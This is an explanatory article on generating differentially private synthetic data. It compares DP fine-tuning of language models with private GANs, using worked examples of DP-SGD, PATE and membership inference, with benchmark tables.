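# Differentially private synthetic text from fine-tuned language models, compared with private GANs

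## What makes a synthetic dataset private?

Hospitals, banks and software companies hold large collections of text that they cannot release, even though outsiders could put it to good use. A hospital may want university researchers to build a tool that finds drug side effects in its clinical notes, and a company may want a contractor to sort its customer complaints. But the documents name people or describe them closely enough for an acquaintance to recognise them, and deleting the names leaves the descriptions in place.

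Synthetic data offers a way round this. The data holder trains a generative model, a program that learns the patterns in a collection and produces new, similar examples, and then shares the model's output instead of the originals. For text, the generator is usually a language model. Earlier work dealt mostly with images and tables and used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce data that a second network cannot tell from real data. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) count more than ten well-funded companies already selling synthetic data, with customers in insurance, healthcare and online retail.

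### Artificial records can still leak

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a document gives the probability of the whole document, and sampling one token after another produces new text. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of mostly public text. Anyone with a smaller collection can then fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on that collection until its output resembles the collection.

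Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the training text more probable. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, points out that the theoretical optimum under this objective is to memorise the token that follows every opening sequence of text in the training set. Pretraining stays far from that optimum because its training set is so large, but a hospital's notes are a much smaller set, and fine-tuning often passes over them several times.

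*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a common test for memorised text, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compares its next 50 with the original. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), outsiders who could only query a model have recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones, and the amount they can recover rises with model size and with how often a passage recurs in the data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that capable models repeat unseen text just as readily when it is already in the prompt, so a match alone does not prove memorisation. A sound test therefore compares training passages with similar passages from outside the training set.

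Vendors often test whether a synthetic dataset is private by checking for near-copies of training records. Commonly, the vendor measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record, and passes the dataset if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than a held-out set of real records is. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely on such checks alone. The European Commission also applied them to synthetic records of cancer patients.

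In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found a leak that a search for near-copies would be unlikely to catch. They planted canaries, artificial records made for the test, among film-review excerpts and news articles. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on each collection, without any formal privacy protection, and used it to generate a synthetic version of that collection. Each of 1,000 canaries had an even chance of being included, and each included canary appeared 12 times. They then used a membership inference attack, which tries to identify the canaries the model trained on, in this case from the synthetic text alone. The attack counted which words appeared next to each other in the synthetic text and used those counts to estimate how probable each canary was. For canaries drawn from the same source as the real records, it reached an AUC of 0.74 on the reviews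 and 0.68 on the news. (AUC is the chance that an included canary gets a higher score than an excluded one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In a similar run on the reviews, eight-word sequences from the canaries almost never appeared in the synthetic text, because the leak came from slight shifts in which words follow which rather than from copying.

An ordinary patient's single note would be harder to detect, because this record was repeated twelve times and the attacker had reference models trained on nearly the same data. But the hospital cannot predict everything a future attacker will know or try, so it needs a limit that holds for any attack.

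### The promise of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) supplies such a limit. It is a property of the procedure that makes a dataset, and no inspection of the finished records can establish it. Take a randomised procedure M, such as the whole path from clinical notes to synthetic notes, and two collections D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

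Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must hold in both directions, so when ε and δ are small, any result M might produce is nearly as likely without a given record as with it. The data holder decides what counts as one record. For text, it may be a single document or everything one person wrote.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by Ted, illustrates the idea with a survey technique called randomised response. A surveyor asks people whether they used illegal drugs last week. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide between yes and no. A drug user says yes with probability 0.75 and a non-user with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. A yes does not prove that the person used drugs, but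 the surveyor can still estimate the overall rate, because about half the answers are random and their effect is easy to subtract.

The same ratio limits what an attacker can learn. Leave δ aside for the moment, and suppose the attacker knows every record except one and wants to find out whether that one was in the collection. Bayes' rule multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which cannot exceed e^ε. From a belief of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the odds can climb to e^ε to 1 at most, which is a belief of e^ε/(1+e^ε). That comes to about 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning*, prove the same bound for training that runs over many steps, even when the attacker sees the result of every step. An attacker with a weaker initial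 suspicion has a lower ceiling:

| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

In their survey of the field, *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call an ε below 1 strong and an ε below 10 reasonable. On the figures above, ε = 8 rules out almost nothing by itself. The argument for such values is that the definition assumes an extreme attacker, whereas a real one often sees only the released data. That is probably true in most deployments, but it is an assumption that the mathematics does not prove. Bernau and colleagues built an attacker with all the knowledge the definition allows and found that the bound can be tight in practice. A data holder who picks a large ε therefore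 needs separate evidence that attacks fail.

No useful value of ε makes identification impossible. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a vendor's promise that identification is impossible as an example of the claims its guidelines should help organisations judge. DP limits only the effect of including any one record, so it does not stop anyone from learning facts about people in general. If a hospital's notes show that smoking damages the lungs, an insurer can raise the premium of a smoker who has never been to that hospital.

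δ makes room for outputs that break the ratio. Gaussian noise, the bell-curve noise that private training uses, always produces some: far out in the tail the ratio of two shifted bell curves grows without bound, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0. People often describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails. Ted, in *The privacy loss random variable*, shows that this is a little crude, because a slight overshoot does less harm than a huge one and the exact δ weights each by its severity. In a head count with Gaussian noise of variance 3, the outputs that break the limit of ε = ln 3 have a total probability of about 0.054, yet a δ of about 0.011 is enough.

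A large δ, however, can allow full records to be exposed. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. If δ were one over the number of records, this procedure would expose one record on average. Practitioners therefore set δ well below that. Ponomareva and colleagues mention using the number of records to the power of −1.1, which is about 0.000003 for 100,000 notes.

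### Composition and post-processing

Privacy losses add up across releases, a rule called composition. Two releases from the same records, with guarantees of ε₁ and ε₂, have a joint guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂, because the probabilities of independent outcomes multiply and e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). The δs add as well. A hospital that answers enough questions about its notes therefore ends up with no meaningful guarantee, even if each answer has a small ε. Tighter theorems give a smaller total, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases when there are many and each has a small ε.

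Post-processing is the property that makes synthetic data attractive. Anything that people compute from a DP output, without going back to the private data, keeps the same guarantee. To see why, suppose someone applies a function F to the output of M. F's result lands in a given set exactly when M's output is one of the inputs that F maps into that set, and the definition of DP already covers every set of outputs of M.

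Suppose the hospital now trains a generator with DP. The trained parameters are the DP output, and sampling text from them doesn't access the notes. The hospital can therefore generate any number of records, and outsiders can inspect them, label them and train any number of later models on them, without increasing the ε and δ from the generator's training. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Yue, Inan and colleagues, 2022) compares this with training each later model directly on the private text with DP. Two such models, each trained at ε = 4, have a joint privacy loss above 4, and every further model adds to it.

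The exemption ends when anyone uses the private data again. If the hospital discards synthetic notes that are too close to real ones, the choice of what to discard depends on the real notes and needs its own privacy budget. Publishing the exact scores of a near-copy check also requires a privacy budget. Ganev and De Cristofaro observe that leading vendors publish these scores for every dataset they generate.

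### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer takes a random batch of records and calculates the gradient of the error, the direction in parameter space in which the error grows fastest. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A single unusual record can have a very large gradient and strongly affect the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents DP-SGD, a method that limits each record's influence at each training step. The paper rejects adding noise to the finished parameters because nobody has a useful, tight description of how far one record can move them, and enough noise for the worst case would make the model useless. A toy model with two parameters and a batch of two records is enough to show how DP-SGD works.

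1. Compute a separate gradient for each record. Say they are (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4).
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, here 1. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by 5 turns it into (0.6, 0.8). The other has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
3. Sum the clipped gradients, which gives (0.9, 0.4). Adding or removing any one record can now move this sum by a distance of at most 1.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1 the draw might be (−0.7, 1.1), and the noisy sum is then (0.2, 1.5).
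5. Divide by the batch size to get (0.1, 0.75), multiply by a learning rate of, say, 0.1, and subtract. The parameters change by −0.01 and −0.075.

In this tiny batch, the noise outweighs the signal. In a batch of a thousand records whose gradients point in roughly the same direction, the sum would be hundreds of times longer and the noise no larger, so private training works better with very large batches. Clipping also limits how much the model can learn from a rare, informative record, because it caps that record's influence at the same level as a common one's.

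Every training step releases more information about the private records, so the trainer must add up the privacy loss over all steps. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss, because any given record is absent from most steps and the attacker does not know which ones. Abadi and colleagues also devised the moments accountant, a tighter way of adding up the losses from Gaussian noise. In their example, each batch holds 1% of the data on average, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training runs for 10,000 steps. The best general theorem at the time gave an ε of about 9.34, while the moments accountant gives about 1.26. For an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record is in the data, this lowers the maximum certainty from 99.99% to 78%. The improvement comes entirely from a better proof, since the noise and the trained model are the same in both cases. Software libraries now use later methods that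 often give even tighter bounds.

DP fine-tuning means applying DP-SGD to a language model already trained on public text, and its guarantee covers the fine-tuning records. It requires much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because it computes a separate gradient for every record.

### Judging the synthetic data

A generator that ignored the private notes would have ε = 0 and be useless, so users also need to know what the synthetic records are good for. The most direct test is to train a model on synthetic data and test it on real data. Yue and colleagues did this with reviews from the website Yelp. They trained one classifier to predict the star rating and another to predict the type of business, both on artificial reviews generated with DP, and scored them on 5,000 real reviews. This score, called downstream accuracy, means little by itself, so they compared it with the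 scores of classifiers trained on real reviews and on artificial reviews generated without DP. The drop from real reviews to non-private artificial ones is the accuracy lost by using artificial text. Any further drop with private artificial reviews is the accuracy lost to clipping and noise. The results apply only to the tasks tested, and a dataset that preserves star ratings well may have lost something that another user needs.

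Two other common measures, FID and MAUVE, compare the real and synthetic collections as wholes. Each begins by passing every record through an existing neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar records get similar lists. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each collection's embeddings and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

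where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical collections score 0, and lower is better. Inception is an image-recognition network; for text, researchers put a sentence-embedding network in its place.

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a measure specifically for machine-written text. It groups the embeddings into clusters and compares the share of the real text in each cluster with the share of the synthetic text. The score drops if synthetic text falls where real text is scarce or misses regions where real text is plentiful. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Both measures depend on the choice of embedding network, so scores from different studies are seldom comparable. Yue and colleagues averaged over five networks for this reason.

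A file of exact copies of the real records would score very well on all of these measures, so leakage has to be tested separately. Most leakage tests use membership inference, often with canaries. DP limits how well such attacks can do. If S in the definition is the set of outputs on which the attacker declares a record present, the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. When δ is negligible, an attack that identifies 30% of the included records and wrongly flags 1% of the excluded ones shows that ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. If the developer claimed ε = 1, the software has a bug or the proof has an error.

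An auditor can conclude much less from a failed attack, since a better one may exist. Meeus and colleagues found that gibberish canaries were the easiest to detect for an attacker who could query the fine-tuned model itself, but they left almost no trace in the synthetic text, because a model prompted for film reviews is unlikely to produce gibberish. Canaries with 30 words of an ordinary review followed by 20 unlikely ones were easier to detect from the synthetic text alone, with an AUC of 0.76. An auditor who had planted only gibberish would have missed this leak.

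## How is a GAN trained to generate private data?

DP-SGD can protect the training data of any network that learns by gradient descent. A GAN contains two such networks, but only one takes the private records as input, so the designer of a private GAN must choose where to add noise.

### The game between generator and discriminator

The generator G is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers z into a record, such as a small image or a row of a table. The discriminator D takes a record and outputs a probability that it is real. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one objective, which Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, write as

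min_G max_D V(G, D) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a random real record and E stands for an average. Suppose D gives every real record a probability of 0.9 and every generated one 0.2. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. A discriminator that always answers 0.5 gets 2 log 0.5, about −1.39. If the generated records had exactly the same distribution as the real ones, no discriminator could do better than that.

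Training alternates between the two networks. The computer draws a batch of real records and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V. It then holds the discriminator fixed, generates another batch and adjusts the generator's parameters to lower V. For every pixel of a generated image, the chain rule gives the direction of change that would make the discriminator rate the image as more real. These directions are the only information the generator receives about the real data.

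The Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator's probability with a score f(x) that can be any number. The discriminator maximises E_x[f(x)] − E_z[f(G(z))], the gap between the average real score and the average generated score, and the generator tries to shrink it. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand would widen the gap without helping the discriminator tell real from fake, so f must be Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two records may differ by at most a constant K times the distance between them. With K = 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated records would have to move to match the real ones. If every real record is the number 3 and every generated record is the number 1, the distance is 2, and it falls steadily as the generated number approaches 3. Under the original objective, a perfect discriminator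 separates 2.9 from 3 as well as it separates 1 from 3, so the generator gets little guidance as its number approaches 3.

In both versions, only the discriminator trains on real records. If its updates are differentially private, the generator has the same ε and δ, because anything it computes from those updates is post-processing. A designer can also train the discriminator without privacy protection, add noise to everything that passes from it to the generator, and discard it after training.

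### Noise on the discriminator's weights

DPGAN, by Xie and colleagues, is a Wasserstein GAN whose discriminator is trained with differential privacy. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the score gap between a real and a generated record changes with the discriminator's weights. It sums these gradients over a batch, adds Gaussian noise, divides by the batch size and updates the weights. It then cuts back any weight outside a fixed range, which was −0.01 to 0.01 in their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. After five such updates, it updates the generator once, without noise.

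DP-SGD clips each record's gradient, but Xie and colleagues limit the discriminator's weights. They prove that this also limits the gradient, and they scale the noise to that limit. The limit is a worst case and grows with the number of connections between layers. Take a small discriminator with two hidden layers of 100 units and a single output, weights of at most 0.01, and activations and slopes of at most 1. Their formula gives a limit of about 202, where a DP-SGD user might clip at 1. The noise must match the limit even if the actual gradients are far smaller.

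The paper's privacy proof is also incomplete, because it states a guarantee for the finished generator without adding up the privacy loss over the full training run. It sets the noise multiplier to 2q√(n log(1/δ))/ε, where q is the fraction of the data in each batch and n is the number of discriminator updates between two generator updates. With batches of 64 images, n = 5, δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the multiplier is about 0.016. But the full run has 500,000 generator updates, and so 2.5 million discriminator updates, all using the same images. Setting n to 2.5 million gives a multiplier of about 11.4, some 700 times as large.

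Later versions of DPGAN use ordinary DP-SGD on the discriminator and add up the privacy loss over the whole run. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes DPGAN as clipping gradients, so the name now covers two mechanisms. *Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) gives a typical set-up, with batches of about 128 real images, gradients clipped to length 1, and a noise multiplier of 1. Each of the discriminator's 1.72 million weights receives its own noise with standard deviation 1, so the total noise has a length of about 1,300 (the square root of 1.72 million), while the clipped gradients of 128 real and 128 generated images add up to a length of at most 256.

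### Noise on the signal to the generator

*GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) adds noise to only part of the generator's gradient. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of two factors: how the discriminator's score changes with each pixel of the generated image, and how each pixel changes with the generator's weights. Only the first factor depends on the discriminator, and therefore on the real data, so GS-WGAN clips that factor and adds noise to it. For a 28×28 image, this means adding noise to 784 values. The method relies on small changes to a record, which are possible with pixels but not with words.

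The clipping bound comes from the way GS-WGAN enforces the Lipschitz condition. It does not restrict the weights. It adds a penalty to the discriminator's objective,

λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²],

where x̂ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes the length of the pixel gradient towards 1. In theory, the best possible discriminator with K = 1 has a gradient of exactly that length almost everywhere on the real and generated data. Clipping at 1 therefore removes little. With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues observed gradient lengths of about 12, give or take 10, and no clipping value suits such a wide range. The privacy guarantee still comes from the clipping, since the penalty only makes long gradients unlikely.

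Leaving the discriminator unprotected increases the privacy loss of each step. In DP-SGD, a private record affects only its own clipped gradient, but here it might change the whole discriminator and, in the worst case, reverse the pixel gradient of every image in the generator's batch. The bound on the privacy loss of one generator update therefore grows in proportion to the batch size. To offset this, Chen and colleagues split the data, for example into 1,000 parts, and train a separate discriminator on each. Every generator update uses one discriminator chosen at random, so a given image can influence only one update in 1,000 on average. With MNIST, that leaves 60 images for each discriminator. They also pretrain the discriminators against a generator that is later discarded, which adds no privacy loss because neither the discriminators nor that generator is released.

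Noise can still be much larger than the gradient when it is added to fewer values. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on a single image's 784 values has a length of about 28, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Averaging over more images would reduce the noise, but each extra image adds to the privacy loss.

DP-Sinkhorn, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021, does without a discriminator. For two small batches, a computer can work out directly how to move the generated records onto the real ones at the lowest cost. The Sinkhorn divergence is a smoothed version of this cost that is quick to compute. Smoothing gives even two identical batches a cost above zero, so the divergence corrects for it:

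S(X, Y) = W(X, Y) − ½W(X, X) − ½W(Y, Y),

where W is the smoothed cost of moving one batch onto another. Real records influence the generator only through the gradient of this quantity, so that is the part that needs protection. Bie and colleagues class DP-Sinkhorn among the alternatives to GANs, since it has no second network to keep in balance with the generator.

### Teachers that vote

A third family of designs replaces noisy gradients with noisy votes. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), for classifiers. The data holder splits the private records into separate parts and trains a teacher model on each, without privacy protection. To label a public record, each teacher votes for a class. Each private record can influence only one teacher,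 and so only one vote. The data holder adds noise to the vote totals and releases only the winning class. A student model then learns from the public records and their noisy labels.

Suppose ten teachers judge whether a record is real, and the vote is 8 to 2 in favour. PATE takes its noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve. Let the scale of the noise be 1/λ, with λ = 0.5. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight above.) Draws of −1.5 and 2.3 turn the totals into 6.5 and 4.3, and "real" still wins. Draws of −4 and 3 would make it 4 to 5 and reverse the result. For a lead of m votes, the chance of a reversal is

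(2 + λm) / (4e^(λm)),

which is about 6% here. By Papernot and colleagues' theorem, each vote costs an ε of at most 2λ.

| λ | Highest ε per vote | Chance that noise reverses 8 to 2 | Chance that noise reverses 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 43% | 6% |

With ten times as many teachers, the same 80% majority can withstand ten times as much noise, which cuts the privacy loss per vote to a tenth. However, each teacher is trained on only a tenth as much data.

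A lopsided vote reveals less about the private data than a close one, because no single teacher could have changed the likely outcome. Papernot and colleagues used this to calculate a tighter bound on the privacy loss. For an MNIST experiment with 100 votes, the general formula gives an ε of 5.80, while their method gives 2.04. The smaller figure depends on how the teachers voted, and therefore on the private data, so publishing it exactly leaks a little more information.

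PATE needs public records for the teachers to label, and a hospital may have none. In *PATE-GAN*, Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019) use the generator's own output instead:

1. Split the private records into parts and assign a teacher discriminator to each.
2. Train each teacher, without noise, to separate its real records from generated ones.
3. Generate a new batch, have the teachers vote "real" or "fake" on every record, and add noise to the totals.
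4. Train a student discriminator on this batch and its noisy labels.
5. Train the generator against the student.

The generator learns from the student because the teachers' votes provide no gradient. The student is never trained on real records, and the generator has no access to the teachers, so the privacy guarantee on the votes extends to both models by post-processing.

PATE-GAN's original settings, as listed in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024), include five student updates for each generator update and batches of 64. Each generator update therefore requires 320 votes, more than three times the number in Papernot and colleagues' whole MNIST experiment. One public implementation, part of the SmartNoise library, limits the privacy loss from each vote by setting λ = 0.001, and uses one teacher for every 1,000 records. A table of 10,000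 rows would have ten teachers, and noise at that level reverses an 8-to-2 vote almost half the time. Even with this much noise, Papernot and colleagues' general formula allows only about 10,000 votes, or 31 generator updates, on a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

The guarantee also fails if the teachers' data overlap. Ganev and colleagues examined six public implementations and found that only two kept the teachers' data separate. In one of the others, an indexing error gave every teacher the last part of the data. The first code released with the PATE-GAN paper had no teachers, only one discriminator trained on all the data. In all six, membership inference attacks that used only the synthetic records revealed more leakage than the stated ε = 1 allows. The two that kept the data separate may have exceeded the limit because PATE-GAN's privacy analysis departs from PATE's in several places.

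Long, Lin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE* that the student can learn what real data look like only if some generated records already resemble them. Few do early in training, and once the generator settles on a narrower range of outputs, the student gets no examples from outside that range.

G-PATE drops the student and sends the teachers' gradients to the generator. Each teacher calculates how to change a generated record so that the teacher is less likely to classify it as fake. Gradients are continuous and voting requires fixed options, so G-PATE divides the range of each coordinate into bins. With a range of −1 to 1 and four bins, a teacher whose gradient is 0.3 votes for the bin from 0 to 0.5. If that bin wins the noisy count, the generator receives its midpoint, 0.25. The generator then trains to bring its output closer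 to the record with these changes applied.

Voting on each pixel of a 28×28 image would take 784 votes per image. G-PATE therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it into far fewer coordinates, holds the votes on those coordinates, and maps the result back to pixels. The matrix does not depend on the private data, so it uses no privacy budget, and the compression works fairly well for images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Chen and colleagues object that someone still has to choose the bins by hand, and that votes on long gradients use so much of the privacy budget that G-PATE needs the compression. GS-WGAN avoids both problems by adding noise directly to the gradient.

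### Which network should be private?

In *DTGAN*, Kunar, Birke and colleagues (2021) built two versions of a GAN for tabular data, applying DP-SGD to the discriminator in one and to the generator in the other. The version with the private discriminator trained better, and they also found DP-SGD better than PATE.

Tables complicate the choice, because their columns depend on each other in ways the discriminator's score may not capture. DTGAN therefore trains its generator on additional errors. One comes from a classifier, trained on real rows, that checks whether a generated row's label fits its other columns. Another compares the averages and spreads of the discriminator's internal features for real and generated rows. Any such error calculated from real rows is another path from the private data to the generator, and needs its own protection and share of the privacy budget.

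The private discriminator also has a weakness, at least as the paper describes it. Kunar and colleagues add noise to the gradients from real rows but not to the gradient of the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty uses points between real and generated rows, so its gradient also carries information about the real rows. Unless the software handles this differently, the stated ε does not cover that information. They also borrow GS-WGAN's clipping value of 1. However, the penalty controls how the score changes with the record, while DP-SGD on a discriminator clips gradients with respect to the weights. Clipping at 1 still limits each row's influence, but the argument that it does little damage no longer applies.

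### Why noise makes GAN training harder

GANs are hard to train even without privacy, because each network learns from the current state of the other. If the discriminator falls behind the generator, it provides poor feedback. This can lead to mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of record and leaves out the rest of the data.

DPGAN weakens only the discriminator. Bie and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy at telling real images from generated ones just before each generator update. Accuracy was about 60% without noise. With noise and one discriminator update per generator update, it fell to 50% at the very start of training, no better than guessing, and never recovered.

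With ten discriminator updates per generator update, training went well at first, but the generator later got worse. After 50,000 discriminator updates, at an ε of about 2.85, the generated digits were varied. By 150,000, training had used more of the privacy budget, and many of the sixes and sevens were slight variations of the same image.

Bie and colleagues' remedy was to update the discriminator 50 or 100 times for each generator update. This uses no more of the privacy budget if the total number of discriminator updates stays fixed, because generator updates are post-processing. In their set-up, a budget of ε = 10 allowed 450,000 discriminator updates. That meant 9,000 generator updates at a ratio of 50 to 1, but only 2,250 at 200 to 1, where the budget ran out before the generator had converged. Reducing the noise was a poor substitute because, with a noise multiplier of 0.4 instead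 of 1, the same budget allowed only 360 discriminator updates.

To check their explanation, they trained a GAN without noise, saved copies along the way and continued training each copy with noise. At low ratios of discriminator to generator updates, the discriminator lost accuracy and the images got worse. At 50 to 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a noise-free run and the images kept improving. When they trained without noise, raising the ratio from 1 to 10 made the results worse. This supports the view that the extra updates help by compensating for the noise.

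The best ratio also changes with the noise level and the batch size, so a data holder has to find it again for each new set-up. Bie and colleagues avoid part of the search by starting at one to one and raising the ratio whenever the discriminator's accuracy drops too low. They measure that accuracy only on generated images, because measuring it on real ones would use up privacy budget. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) likewise reports that settings for DP-CTGAN and PATE-CTGAN, two private versions of a popular GAN for tables, were hard to carry over from one dataset to another. Every trial run on the private data reveals something about it, so if a data holder tries many settings and publishes the best result, the total privacy loss is greater than the ε of the final run.

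## What did private GANs achieve on images and tables?

Researchers mostly tested early private GANs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same size and format as MNIST but shows clothing instead of digits. The usual score is the downstream accuracy of a ten-class image classifier, so guessing would give 10%.

### Early scores on small images

Bie and colleagues gathered the published scores and added their own. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy, then the FID of the generated images.

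| Method | MNIST, ε = 10 | MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 10 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | 80%, FID 305 | 40%, FID 470 | 61%, FID 433 | 11%, FID 472 |
| PATE-GAN | 67%, FID 254 | 42%, FID 232 | 62%, FID 229 | 42%, FID 253 |
| GS-WGAN | 80%, FID 61 | 14%, FID 490 | 65%, FID 131 | 17%, FID 587 |
| G-PATE | 81%, FID 151 | 59%, FID 153 | 69%, FID 172 | 58%, FID 215 |
| DataLens, a later design with teachers | 81%, FID 174 | 71%, FID 186 | 71%, FID 168 | 65%, FID 195 |
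| DPGAN as retrained by Bie and colleagues | 95%, FID 13 | 81%, FID 53 | 75%, FID 62 | 69%, FID 126 |

A classifier trained on the real images gets 99.2% on MNIST and 92.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Classifiers trained on images from the early private GANs were much less accurate at ε = 10, and some were close to useless at ε = 1.

The figures come from several laboratories and vary a good deal depending on who ran the code. For DPGAN on MNIST at ε = 10, the table shows one team's result of 80% accuracy and an FID of 305, while another team reported 63% and 179. The first team's images were further from the real ones by FID, but the classifier trained on them was more accurate, so neither score can replace the other.

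The last row of the table shows the plainest design, DP-SGD on the discriminator, with a better training schedule. With one discriminator update per generator update, Bie and colleagues' DPGAN scored 40.3% on MNIST at ε = 10, with an FID of 205. With 50 discriminator updates per generator update, it scored 93.0% with an FID of 18.5, for the same privacy loss. On Fashion-MNIST the best ratio was about 100 to 1, which gave 71.7%. Lowering the noise while keeping the ratio at one to one raised the MNIST score to at most 57.5%.

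Two more changes raised the MNIST score slightly. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 images brought it to 94.0%, and adjusting the ratio during training brought it to 95.1%. With larger batches, the discriminator also needed fewer extra updates. The best ratio was only 5 to 1 with 2,048 images and a noise multiplier of 4.

Even without these two changes, the retrained DPGAN beat GS-WGAN, PATE-GAN, G-PATE and DataLens on both datasets, by both measures and at both values of ε. The smallest margin was over DataLens on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, where DPGAN scored 64.9% against 64.8%. The other four models all split the data among discriminators, leaving each with few images. Choosing training settings carefully would therefore have improved results more than several years of work on cleverer designs did. This conclusion needs some caution because Bie and colleagues searched over many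 settings and their ε covers only a single training run.

On Fashion-MNIST, privacy is no longer the main source of error. The same GAN without noise reaches 79.5%. The private images score 18 points below real ones, and about 13 of those points are lost to the GAN itself and 5 to clipping and noise. Faces are harder to generate privately. On 32×32 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a gender classifier scored 92.0% with non-private images and 82.4% with private ones, and the FID rose from 30 to 171.

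### Diffusion models replace GANs

Bie and colleagues acknowledged that DPDM, which appeared at about the same time, was better than their GAN. DPDM applies DP-SGD to a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the random noise that has been mixed into a real image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps. Because there is only one network, DP-SGD cannot upset the balance between two, as it can in a GAN. DPDM also mixes each training image with noise at several strengths, averages the resulting gradients and clips the average. This gives a steadier gradient without adding to the privacy loss.

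*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on seven datasets, using generators of about the same size. It also corrected a common flaw in earlier evaluations, in which researchers saved a classifier at several points in training and reported the version that did best on the real test images. This inflates the score and uses private data in a way that the stated ε does not cover. Gong and colleagues instead chose the version that scored best on a separate set of real images, after adding noise to each version's count of correct answers. At ε = 1, this lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average. The table shows some of their corrected results at ε = 10, in per cent.

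| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (gender) | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-WGAN | 75.3 | 56.7 | 21.3 | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| DPGAN | 92.7 | 70.3 | 30.5 | 89.2 | 79.6 |
| DPDM | 97.7 | 85.6 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 79.5 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 97.4 | 85.4 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 84.8 |
| PrivImage | 97.8 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 92.0 | 82.9 |
| DP-LoRA | 97.1 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 87.0 |
| Real images | 99.7 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 97.7 | 87.7 |

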